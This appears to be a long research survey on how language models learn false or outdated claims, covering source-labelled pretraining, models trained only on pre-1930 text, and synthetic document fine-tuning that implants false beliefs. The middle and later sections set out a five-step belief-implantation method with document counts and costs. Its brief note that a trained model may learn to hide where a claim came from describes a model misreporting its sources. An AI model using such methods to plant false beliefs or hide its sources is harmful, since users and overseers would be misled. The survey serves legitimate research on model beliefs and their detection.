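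*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that when 13 models read conflicting claims in a prompt, they preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. Similarly, the source's stated credibility hardly matters when researchers implant a claim by fine-tuning a model on many generated documents.

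### Training with source labels

Developers usually pretrain models on documents with no record of their source. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which measures how well models judge sources, argues that models must therefore tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. An obvious remedy is to name the source at the top of each document.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents labelled with their web domains, such as en.wikipedia.org. They included the domain for the first 90 percent of training and left it out for the rest, so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score on ten tests of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

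The labels also let a user choose a source. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9 percent when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 53.6 percent with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 54.7 percent with no address. This suggests that the model separates text by source. The effect on misconceptions was less clear. With no address in the prompt, the labelled model scored 38.5 percent on TruthfulQA, compared with 35.2 percent for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text and 37.8 percent for one trained on 50 percent more. Each figure comes from a single training run.

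Replacing each domain with a random string gave the same average score. The labels therefore seem to help by showing which documents belong together rather than which are reliable. Results differ on whether labeling quality directly helps. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training but quality scores did not, whereas *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores helped if they were detailed enough.

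Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, came closer to testing a contact point. They trained models on news articles labelled with their web address, country and continent, then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as when the school year starts. Each question came with two countries, and the model had to change its preferred answer to suit each one. A model with 3 billion parameters did so for 24.1 percent of the pairs, slightly more than the 21.4 percent for a model trained without labels but given the same information in the prompt. The problem is similar when two communities disagree about the shape of the earth, except that only one of the answers is true.

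*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial languages, that training with labels can also make models worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short passage. A child's question about why it gets dark has no label, so a model that relies on labels might be worse at working out what kind of answer to give.

### Pseudoscience in scholarly style

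Formal style is a useful cue because formal text is probably more accurate on average. But homeopaths also publish journals with abstracts, statistics and references. If a model learned from real medical journals to rely on scholarly style as heavily as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model relied on its more reliable source, it could treat a homeopathic journal's false claims as true and give too little weight to a nurse who correctly contradicts them on a forum.

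Style therefore helps least with the doctrines that are hardest to reject on other grounds. A model could separate much flat-earth writing by its style, since it appears in forum posts and videos, but that doctrine already has many contact points. Homeopathy has fewer, and its journals look like other medical journals. Anyone with a language model can now write false claims in a scholarly style, as Alber and colleagues did with their medical articles.

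To reject false claims written in a scholarly style, a model would need to weigh evidence about the claims themselves, such as the results of careful trials, because better style detection would not help. A direct test would reverse the usual pairing by presenting a coherent false system in journal articles and the correct account in an equal number of forum posts. If the model then preferred the false system on questions that neither set had covered, it would be separating claims by style rather than truth.

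For abandoned science, the date of a text is a better cue than its style to whether its claims are true. Priestley reported his experiments on phlogiston as carefully as Lavoisier reported his on oxygen, so a reader needs to know later chemistry to tell which of them to believe.

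## Models trained only on old text

Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the *luminiferous ether*, much as sound travels through air. A modern model has learned this theory along with a century of text explaining why physicists gave it up. A model trained only on text from before a fixed date, or *cutoff*, can learn the theory without the later refutation. Training such a model is a natural experiment, because researchers don't have to invent a false system or write documents about it. The experiment could show whether a model defaults to a coherent old theory when almost nothing in its training text contradicts it.

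### Three models and their sources

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B (a family of models) | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, from 1913 to 1946 |

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained the language model talkie on English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions published up to 1930 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They chose 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to that date. To catch misdated documents, they built a program that flags word sequences typical of later periods. Some later text still got through. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his New Deal laws, and the current version can give a little information about the United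 Nations and the division of Germany.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took 98 percent of TypewriterLM's training text from digitised books in Harvard's library and removed library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes. The economic historians who built Ranke-4B dropped documents of doubtful date and, where a document had several possible dates, used the latest. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth say that models trained only on old text reproduce the beliefs of a period more reliably than modern models do, but they give no figures.

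Later knowledge can also enter when developers turn the model into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned talkie on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude to grade its answers and hold practice conversations with it, which they acknowledge made its behaviour less true to the period. A modern grader might give higher scores to answers that agree with modern science. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring every word in TypewriterLM's practice answers, apart from common function words, to come from an old source passage.

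### How much later knowledge gets in

One check is to measure how well a model predicts descriptions of historical events, in bits per byte of text, where a higher number means worse prediction. TypewriterLM scored 1.24 for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. For talkie, the figure rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s.

Luo and colleagues also asked the models about 1,744 events. The chat version of talkie gave correct information beyond what was in the question for 53.3 percent of events before its cutoff and 0.9 percent of later ones. The figures for one chat version of TypewriterLM were 20.3 and 0.6 percent. A model that gives correct information about only a fifth of the events before its cutoff would also miss most of the later events that leaked into its training text. If the models gave correct information about leaked events as often as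 about earlier ones, the training text would cover about 3 percent of the later events for TypewriterLM and just under 2 percent for talkie. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents.

Luo and colleagues traced some of the leaks and found that the library catalogue sometimes dates a periodical by the year it began. TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, probably from a series on American minerals that started in 1882. An earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which it had probably learned about from a congressional journal that started in 1789. This kind of leak is a particular problem for a study of old science, because scientists publish mostly in long-running journals.

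Later editions of old books cause a similar problem. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) tried to train a Classical Chinese model on text written before 1840 and first dated many books by the dynasty named in their opening lines. This placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Even after a thorough repair of the data, one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Such notes could correct the theory that the book teaches.

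The remaining leaks may matter little here. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) estimates that the later material remaining from one of its two sources of old Polish text makes up between 0.04 and 0.38 percent of the whole collection. Krestnikov's models usually followed the more frequent of two rules, so a few pages on relativity should not change a model's usual answer about the ether. On a narrow subject, however, the leaked pages could be a much larger share of the relevant text.

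### Which theories had no opposition

A theory that is wrong today may already have had opponents before the cutoff. The following table describes scientific opinion at two of the cutoffs, based on the general history of science and not on a count of documents. Beriberi is a disease of the nerves and heart caused by a lack of vitamin B1.

| Older view | English text up to 1913 | English text up to 1930 |
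|---|---|---|
| The continents have always been where they are now | Almost unopposed | Majority view; most English-speaking geologists rejected continental drift |
| Light travels through an ether | Disputed; many physicists relied on it, but Einstein's 1905 theory of relativity did not need it | Mostly abandoned in new physics, but assumed in older books |
| Parents pass on traits they acquired during their lives | Disputed | Still disputed, though most geneticists rejected it |
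| An infection causes beriberi | Disputed; some physicians already blamed diet | Mostly abandoned |
| Bad air causes cholera | Abandoned, but common in older books | Abandoned, but common in older books |

Only the theory that continents are fixed comes close to the ideal test case, a theory with no serious rival in the training text. The ether theory would suit a comparison between versions of Ranke-4B, because text up to 1946 contains far more about relativity than text up to 1913. Questions about the cause of cholera would test whether a model adopts the view in the newest text or the view that appears most often.

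Some evidence suggests that talkie does not follow the newest text in its training data. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, an essay by a historian who tested talkie before its release, describes asking it 100 times what year it was. The median answer was around 1860. One answer named Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930, as the American president, and another named James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. In 1860 many physicians still blamed cholera on bad air, so talkie might give that explanation too, even though its training text includes decades of bacteriology.

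According to the essay, the wording of a prompt also changes which period the model's output resembles. A request for a poem that spelled "Discoveries" with a capital D produced Victorian verse, while more modern wording produced something closer to the 1920s. A single model can therefore separate periods, and an experimenter who asks about cholera in old-fashioned English might get an older theory than one who asks in plain modern words. The chat training may have had a similar effect, since one of the etiquette manuals dates from 1859.

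### What the models answer about science

Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of how these models answer questions about the ether, heredity, continental drift or the causes of disease. The closest is Luo and colleagues' test of several models on school science questions. On the easier questions, talkie got 55.8 percent right and TypewriterLM 43.3 percent, compared with 77.4 percent for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. Guessing would score about 25 percent. The results do not show how many of the wrong answers came from old theories and how many from poor reading or reasoning.

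Levine and colleagues have a better basis for comparison, because they trained a "modern twin" of talkie on recent web pages, with the same design and amount of computation. The twin scored higher on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The published comparison uses only standard tests. Asking both models about the older views in the table would show how much the training text affects their answers.

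Individual conversations are much weaker evidence, and their errors are hard to interpret. In one exchange a user posted online, talkie's answer was that a current strong enough to pass through a resistance of 100 ohms has a pressure of 100 volts. That is true only for a current of one ampere, which physicists knew long before 1930, so the answer is a garbled version of electrical theory rather than a superseded theory. A tester would have to compare each wrong answer with what books of the period taught to tell which kind of error it is.

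It is also unclear whether these models present a period theory as settled, as disputed or as the view of one school. Another user asked talkie whether India would ever be free. Its answer was that India would certainly never be free from British rule, although the Indian National Congress had adopted complete independence as its goal in 1929. The answer presented one side of a dispute of the period as certain. But this is one answer about politics, and another attempt might produce a different one, as happened with the presidents. Its confident tone could also come from the manuals and encyclopedias in talkie's chat training, which rarely present two sides.

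*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model that applied old ideas to modern subjects. It explained the internet in the language Qing dynasty officials used to write about manufacturing quotas, and artificial intelligence through Buddhist ideas of wisdom and karma. When asked whether a cat could be emperor, it answered yes and went on to discuss filial piety. A new distance can be worked out from the flat-earth map, but the model's answer about artificial intelligence would be hard to predict from Buddhist doctrine. The old ideas therefore seem to have supplied its vocabulary more than its conclusions.

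A proper test would include theories with and without serious opponents at the training cutoff. Researchers would ask each question many times, in neutral wording and in the style of different decades, and count how often the model mentions a rival view. They should also measure the probabilities the model assigns before chat training, to separate the effect of the theory's content from the effect of chat training on how the model answers.

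### Asking a modern model to write from the past

Prompting a modern model to write as if it were 1914 is much cheaper than training a new one. But Göttlich and colleagues argue that no prompt can fully remove what the model knows about later events, just as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot forget the Second World War.

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested whether prompting could make OpenAI's GPT-4o write like an early twentieth-century book. They gave it passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. A separate model, trained to date prose, then estimated when each continuation was written. The estimates for the real books peaked in the early twentieth century, whereas those for GPT-4o peaked in the twenty-first. Giving GPT-4o 20 examples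 instead of one did not help.

The comparison model was GPT-1914, which has 774 million parameters and was trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. Its continuations received almost the same range of dates as the real books, although they made less sense than GPT-4o's. The dating test therefore measures style and is weak evidence of whether a model can reason within an old theory.

Underwood and colleagues tested content with 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on beriberi, which writers of the time often explained as a fungal disease. Another was a 1913 description of a colourful sunrise on the moon, written before anyone had seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. The researchers wrote a question for each passage and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 of the questions and passages at a time, keeping the rest for testing.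 Experts judged 80 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers plausible for 1914, compared with 48 percent for the same model without fine-tuning and 64 percent for the larger GPT-4o.

The experts found these judgements difficult, so the researchers added a second test. New experts saw four answers to each question and had to pick the one from a real period source. They picked the real passage 56 percent of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30 percent, GPT-4o's 10 percent and the untuned small model's 4 percent. Random guessing would select each answer 25 percent of the time.

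*Chronologic*, a benchmark from September 2026, found a similar contrast between style and knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B, a modern model, scored 50.2 on knowledge of the past, and the chat version of talkie scored 22.6. But the apparent dates of Qwen's answers were off by an average of 84 years, compared with 13 for talkie. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 both date from 2024, so the best current models may do better.

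These results suggest that modern models only partly separate old knowledge from new. The prompted models in Underwood and colleagues' study inserted disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that" in up to 20 percent of answers, depending on the model. No writer in 1914 would have used such a disclaimer, so the modern account evidently influenced these answers even though the models were instructed to give the old one. The fine-tuned model could hardly have learned what people in 1914 believed about beriberi from 200 passages on other subjects. It must have learned much of this in pretraining, and fine-tuning made it easier to bring out. Joshi and colleagues reasoned in the same way about truthful personas.

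Training on modern text may also make it harder for a model to reproduce an old theory. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025), a study of early modern science, argues that models trained on modern text would place "phlogiston" and "ether" far from other scientific terms. Such a model could explain that phlogiston was a mistake but fail to follow a chemist who used it as a working concept. The argument is plausible, but the study offers it as a reason for using a historical model and does not measure the effect. None of these experiments examined the models' internal workings, but Sturgeon and colleagues did examine those of modern models playing historical figures.

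### One theory or two

Suppose a model trained on text up to 1913 always answered that the continents have never moved. This would show that an old theory becomes the default when nothing opposes it, as we would expect from description length and Krestnikov's experiments. It would not show whether the model had learned the theory as fact or as what writers say, because nearly every writer in its training text agrees. It also would not show how a model weighs fixed continents against plate tectonics when it has learned both.

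The answers would not reliably show what people believed in 1913 either. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues make this point in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) about their own study, in which volunteers talked with talkie. Printed books overrepresent educated men, and the books used to train TypewriterLM come almost entirely from one university's library. This is a minor problem for studying how models learn false systems, as long as researchers compare the answers with the training text and not with public opinion.

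Researchers could study how a model handles two competing theories by adding later text to its training data in measured amounts. Liu did something similar by training three small Classical Chinese models on collections with different end dates. Each took about four hours to train on a single processor. With later court records added, the model assigned higher probability to descriptions of events after 1840, and the difference began in the 1820s, where the added records start. The same method could begin with physics text from before 1905 and add text about relativity until it made up 1, 10 or 50 percent of the training text about light. If the model stopped asserting that the ether exists while relativity was still in the minority, that would suggest something other than frequency had influenced it, such as relativity's better fit with reported measurements.

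## Fine-tuning a modern model on documents from a false world

Adding relativity to old physics text in measured amounts would require training a new model for each amount. Continuing to train a finished model on documents in which a chosen false claim is true takes much less compute. This method, called *synthetic document fine-tuning*, lets researchers control the claim and the number and style of the documents, and compare the model before and after training. A finished model has usually learned the truth already, so the false claim has to compete with it.

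### Writing the documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, described the method and tested it on several models. They had practical uses in mind, such as replacing a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects with errors. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers supply a *universe context*, a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true.
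2. They break the description down into a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, a language model lists kinds of documents that might mention it, such as textbooks and news articles, and plans specific documents of each kind.
4. The language model writes the documents, then criticises and revises each one.
5. The researchers fine-tune the target model on the documents with the same next-word loss as in pretraining.

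Slocum and colleagues used a similar procedure. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, for roughly $80. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages because models trained only on the generated documents tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

Half of the fine-tuning documents assume the same false claim. No real doctrine makes up nearly as large a share of a model's training text, so the method can show what a model can absorb, but not how much it absorbs from the web.

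### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues use the term *belief depth* for how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and measured the belief depth of each. They sorted the facts into four classes by plausibility.

| Class | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training text ends | 5 | A failed uprising against the Assad regime in Syria in December 2024 |
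| Earlier events | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and uses it to seal cracks |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

Each universe context adds enough detail to make a small story. In the one closest to pseudoscience, financial traders unconsciously prefer prices related to the Fibonacci numbers. The story includes a discoverer, brain scans, an analysis of 14 million trades and a hedge fund that profited from the finding. Another is a conspiracy theory in which Western intelligence agencies invented the Berlin Wall, then built a real one in late 1989 as evidence for the lie. The researchers classed the Fibonacci story as subtle and the Berlin Wall story as egregious.

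They also tried two other ways of implanting each claim. One was to state it in the *system prompt*, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before a conversation starts. The other was to edit the model's weights directly, replacing one association, such as the one between France and Paris, with another. Direct editing did poorly throughout, often implanting one part or consequence of a claim but failing to link the parts into a coherent story.

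Prompting and synthetic documents both led the model to use the false facts in tasks that did not mention them, though less reliably when the facts were egregiously false. When asked whether a finance degree should include psychology and neuroscience, the model trained on the Fibonacci story recommended both and cited the invented research. The documents were all in English, but models trained on them gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

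Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false account or the true one, and the researchers generally left out ambiguous answers. The results for events after the training text ends are also less impressive than they look. The researchers had picked surprising real events, so the model often favoured the false version even before fine-tuning.

### Gravity and the length of a month

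The implanted law of gravity contradicts the known orbits of the moon and planets as well as the textbook formula. Doubling the distance between two bodies divides the force by four under the real law and by eight under the false one. The moon is about 60 times as far from the earth's centre as the ground is. If the false law gave falling apples their usual acceleration, the earth's gravity at the moon's distance would be 60 times weaker than it is, and the moon would take about 210 days to circle the earth instead of 27. The planets' orbits would also be unstable.

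A universe context can deal with some of these problems. Slocum and colleagues give the example of the length of a year, which the context can either change or explain away. But the model was trained on a great deal of astronomy, and a few paragraphs cannot cover all of it.

Wang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, after training on documents about the cubic law, used that law to solve a physics problem. But when they showed it descriptions of both the cubic law and the real one and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the real one. Slocum and colleagues later found the same inconsistency in Llama when they asked it to criticise a text based on the false law. The false law also affected Llama's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

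The likely reason is that a physics problem needs only a formula, so the model can answer it without using what it knows about the moon. A request to find errors implies that the text contains some, and a comparison shows the model the true law. In the source-mixture formula, the prompt changes which account is more probable. The model separates the two laws by task instead of by speaker, but this would not help a student who asked only for the answer to a homework problem.

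Plausible claims showed this split much less often. The model's answers depended mainly on how strongly a claim conflicted with what the model had learned before fine-tuning. The probability that the model gave to the false answers in multiple-choice questions before fine-tuning explained about 60 percent of the variation between facts on most tests. The model's own rating of a claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor.

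### Arguments, evidence and longer reasoning

Prompting and synthetic documents had similar effects until someone challenged the claim. The false claim was that Kansas voters had passed an abortion amendment by 52 percent to 48, when in fact 59 percent had rejected it. The researchers showed the model trained on synthetic documents an answer based on the false version, told it that a different model had written the answer, and asked what was wrong. It raised minor objections about the details of an abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. A model given the claim only in its system prompt reported the real result.

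The trained models also kept most of their claims through a four-turn debate with another model. In the Kansas debate, the trained model defended the result with details from its universe context, such as unexpectedly high turnout in rural counties. So a coherent story gives a model material for answering objections, just as the spotlight sun gives flat-earthers an answer about time zones. When the researchers pointed out known facts that contradicted a claim, the models often replied vaguely that the matter required a nuanced understanding.

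Detailed evidence reduced belief in the implanted claims more than argument did. Belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth. But when the search returned the false account to a model that had not been fine-tuned on the false documents, that model's belief in the claims rose by about as much. The models accepted whichever account the search returned, so the corrections are weak evidence that they can recognise the truth.

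Longer reasoning made almost no difference to how much a model believed implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. They asked it to think in more steps, to analyse the question more rigorously, or to imagine having anything from five seconds to a working day. They also forced it to reason for a set number of tokens. None of these methods consistently reduced belief up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which the model only repeated itself.

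The model switched between the false account and the true one while reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. When it did, it usually moved to the true account on egregious claims and to the false one on plausible claims. In one example it noted that baking a cake at 350°F is common advice, then settled on 450°F anyway. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning does not reward models for questioning their own deeply held beliefs. If so, a model that reasons more will mostly draw further conclusions from the false premise. A model trained to check its premises might do better.

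In model families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, belief in the false claims stayed level or rose with size, perhaps because larger models learn more from each document. Krestnikov similarly found that larger models were no better at rejecting a single false rule.

### Consistent documents and credible sources

The experiment most relevant to coherence varied the documents themselves. Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents, which contradicted the universe context in places, supported the claim only vaguely and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as unfilled placeholders for names. They then had Claude revise the documents with a different aim each time. Removing contradictions and stating the claim more directly each increased belief substantially, while making the documents more realistic increased it much less.

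A mistake in the earlier study had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the documents greatly strengthened belief. They later discovered that they had not given the universe context to the model writing the first drafts, so some drafts were inconsistent. After they fixed this, revision helped only modestly.

Models may believe claims because the claims support each other, but frequency could also explain it, because contradictions make the central claim less common. If some documents about cakes give 400°F, fewer are left to give 450°F, and Krestnikov's experiments show that frequency alone can decide which answer a model prefers. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to repeat the central claim equally often in both sets of documents and vary only whether the surrounding claims fit it.

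Belief in the claim was about the same whether the documents attributed it to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. Replacing technical terms with everyday language lowered belief on some tests. However, the largest drop was on a test that used technical language itself, so the plainer documents may have just matched the test less well.

This seems to conflict with the experiments of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in which a model learned more from a reliable source. Their model had first seen many examples in which one source was right and the other wrong. Slocum and colleagues gave their model no such examples and relied on whatever it had learned about famous institutions in pretraining. The number of documents may also matter, since the credibility of each one may make little difference when 40,000 of them make the same claim.

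The researchers also varied how many different plans the documents came from, while keeping the total at 40,000. In the least varied set, every document was a paraphrase of a single text. Paraphrases were enough to make the model give the false answer to direct questions, but varied documents were much better at getting it to use the claim in estimates and practical tasks. A doctrine like astrology, which appears in horoscopes, manuals, advice columns and dating profiles, may therefore be more likely to affect a model's reasoning than a repeated slogan, which the model may only learn to recite.

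Typically, 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, were enough to teach a model a plausible false claim. For egregious claims, belief kept increasing with more documents, and with more distinct ones. Belief in the claim that programmers routinely mark code for reviewers to skip was 80 percent after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50 percent after training on 2,000 documents repeated 20 times.

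### Documents labelled as false

Slocum and colleagues tested an explicit source cue by starting every training document with a warning that it was false. In another version, they listed exactly which parts were untrue. The warnings weakened the model's belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. Attributing the documents to a country called "Makebelievistan" had the same result. When asked directly whether it could trust these documents, the model easily identified them as false, but it apparently did not apply that judgement to what it learned from them.

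The next-word objective partly explains this. After reading the warning, the model still has to predict every word of the false text, and it can do that best by learning the false account. It could store the warning with the account and use the account only after similar warnings, but this training doesn't show it what to say when the warning is missing.

One change did prevent belief. The researchers trained the model on conversations with a system prompt stating that the account was false and instructing the model to pretend it was true. Without that prompt, the model gave true answers again, even when the false claims were plausible. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents was less effective and not enough to prevent belief. Slocum and colleagues think that the conversations changed the part of the model that plays roles and left its usual truthful character alone.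 They did not test this explanation, but the result shows that a model can learn a false account in detail without believing it.

### What truth probes detect

Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on simple facts about topics such as companies and plants. The probe usually classified the implanted claims as true and the corresponding facts as false. The egregious claims were again the exception. But the probe also classified false claims as true when the model had only read them in its system prompt, and the model soon gave those claims up when challenged. A high score on such a probe is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief.

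In a stricter second test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model, using the same kind of documents for both. They then trained probes to tell true from false across these facts and 20 others they had not implanted, leaving out one fact at a time for testing. Because the implanted true facts also came from generated documents, a probe could not succeed just by recognising the style of the training text. The probes detected most of the false facts, but they missed all the false events from after the model's training text ends and three of the five earlier ones.

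The researchers broke one of these probes down into recognisable features to see what it was using. A feature that responds to conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the American government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, counted towards "false", as did one for impossible hypothetical situations. The model may therefore represent some implanted claims a little like widely discussed theories that it treats as untrue. However, other features responded to whether something was normal or surprising. The generated documents used words such as "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may partly have detected this wording rather than disbelief.

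### One model for any false claim

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires a new training run for every claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model that would adopt any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts on subjects from astronomy to video games and trained Qwen3-8B on documents about them, each preceded by a tag containing the relevant fact. Some tags contained true facts, so that the tag itself would not signal a falsehood.

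They then tested the model on false facts it had never seen. An answer counted as belief only if it relied on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. One test fact was that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The questions about it included a request for a travel itinerary suited to the capital's altitude.

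Part of the increase comes from the model no longer naming its source. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts, the original model relied on the fact in the tag in 30 percent of its answers, and in 8 percent it did so without saying where the fact came from. After training on 500 documents per fact, these figures rose to 57 and 32 percent. In the terms of the Scientist AI proposal, the model had learned to treat a communication act as a fact.

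The tag is also a source cue, and the experiment shows that a model can easily learn to ignore such cues. In preliminary runs, Sutradhar and Roger varied the *learning rate*, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. At the lowest rate, the model became more likely to assert false facts only when they were in the tag. At two higher rates, it also asserted them when there was no tag. The same documents can therefore lead to separation or absorption, depending on the learning rate.

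To look for hidden doubt, the researchers used a tool that translates activity in the model's middle layers into words. When the tag contained a false fact, the tool produced words such as "false" and "incorrect" for the original model. For the trained model, these words were about as rare as they were for true facts. Yet when a user pushed back, the trained model's beliefs held up less well than those from ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning, so the absence of internal doubt did not make them robust.

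Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for using a fact without mentioning the tag. This raised the scores further, but they warn that the model may have learned to hide its source without believing the fact any more deeply. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and scores were lower on false facts from two public collections.

### Four accounts of why people use chatbots

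In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) implanted a general view of people instead of a single fact. They described four worlds that differ in why most people use AI chatbots. In the prosocial world, users want to help others, and in the antisocial world, they want to exploit others. In the third world, they mainly pursue legitimate personal goals, and in the fourth, they just want to finish a task.

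The researchers wrote matching documents for all four worlds, based on 1,625 realistic scenarios, and trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B on 12,358 documents from each world. For example, four policy briefs describe researchers who use a chatbot to review the literature on a subject. In the prosocial version they want to make findings accessible to the public, while in the antisocial version they leave out contrary evidence to mislead funders. Because the subjects and genres are the same in every world, they cannot explain the differences between the models.

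Each model came to endorse its own world's account of users. The models' estimates of users' motives still differed after a system message told them that their training had included false information. Kumar and colleagues also fitted a truth probe on the original model, using statements about cities and translations of Spanish words. The probe scored each trained model's own account as truer than the three rival accounts, and this result held for negated statements. Stated beliefs shifted even when antisocial documents made up 1 percent of the training tokens, so the effect does not depend on the very large doses that Slocum and colleagues used.

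The antisocial model's view of chatbot users spread to people in general. The model reported less trust in others and rated the world as less good and less safe. In a trust game, it had $10 and could send any part of it to another player. The amount sent tripled, and the other player could return some of it. Kumar and colleagues showed the model a record of ten earlier games in which the other player had returned very little. The model sent that player an average of $0.08, but it sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return, so the training had made it suspicious of people, not just careful with money.

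The models did not always act on what they said they expected. After a record of ten fair exchanges, the prosocial and antisocial models expected almost the same return from a chatbot user if they sent all $10 ($14.9 and $15.2), but the prosocial model sent about $8.6 and the antisocial model $3.7. As with the cubic law of gravity, an implanted belief can affect one kind of answer and not another. When the researchers repeated the experiments with OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, most of the main results were similar, but some details of the trust game differed. For example, when a random device with an exploitative record decided the return, the prosocial version of OLMo sent more than the antisocial one ($6.5 against $3.5), while the prosocial version of Qwen sent less ($5.4 against $7.2).

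### Isolated facts and connected systems

Slocum and colleagues list as a limitation that they implanted isolated facts rather than large, interconnected systems of belief. Their universe contexts are coherent, but each is built to support one claim. The two later studies go further, in different ways.

Sutradhar and Roger used thousands of false claims that did not share a common theory. Their model learned to build on whatever claim it found in the tag, which is useful for reasoning within a false system. But the experiments do not show what happens when many false claims support one another.

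The four-worlds experiment is closer, because one general idea produced suspicion that the training documents never described, in games and towards strangers. But that idea is more an attitude than a theory. Like the conspiracy theorists' rule that the official account is false, it predicts suspicion but few specific claims. The antisocial account also contradicts few firm facts, since nobody has measured users' motives as precisely as flight times.

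Political views are another connected system, though not a body of false claims. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* tests how far the effects of training a model on liberal or conservative conversations spread. The effects were weaker on questions further in meaning from those conversations, but the training still influenced a task about gender bias. This suggests that related beliefs change together to some extent.

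None of these experiments compares a coherent system with an equally large set of unrelated falsehoods. Kumar and colleagues could have added a fifth set of documents with motives assigned at random. Without a comparison like that, we can't tell whether the models' suspicion comes from a coherent picture of the world or just from thousands of statements about dishonest users.

The results for single facts still suggest that models would defend homeopathy more often than a flat earth. Many homeopathic claims resemble the subtle falsehoods, which models usually defended, while the flat earth resembles the egregious ones, which they often gave up when asked to look for errors. But models might respond differently to a whole system of false claims. Documents that gave false figures for the moon and the planets as well as a false law of gravity might remove the contradictions that exposed the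 law. They would also add new claims that could conflict with the rest of what the model has learned about astronomy.

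## What happens where false claims meet well-established facts

A model that learns a false law of gravity has already learned a lot of astronomy that contradicts it. The model could reject the false law, revise the astronomy, or keep both and use each for different tasks, as Llama did with the inverse cube law. In some experiments, the model stops giving the old answer but gives no consistent new one.

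### What should follow from a changed fact

When one fact changes, others should change with it. For example, a footballer who joins a team in Miami probably also lives in a new country. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) called such consequences *ripple effects* and tested whether models infer them. The tests used models from 2023 and earlier, and mostly methods that edit a model's weights directly.

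In one example, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should then also name Prince as Carminowe's sibling and be able to give the profession of Prince's new sibling. It should name Carminowe even when the question refers to "Prince Roger Nelson" or to the founder of Paisley Park Records. But it should still correctly name Prince's mother and identify Tyka Nelson as his sibling too.

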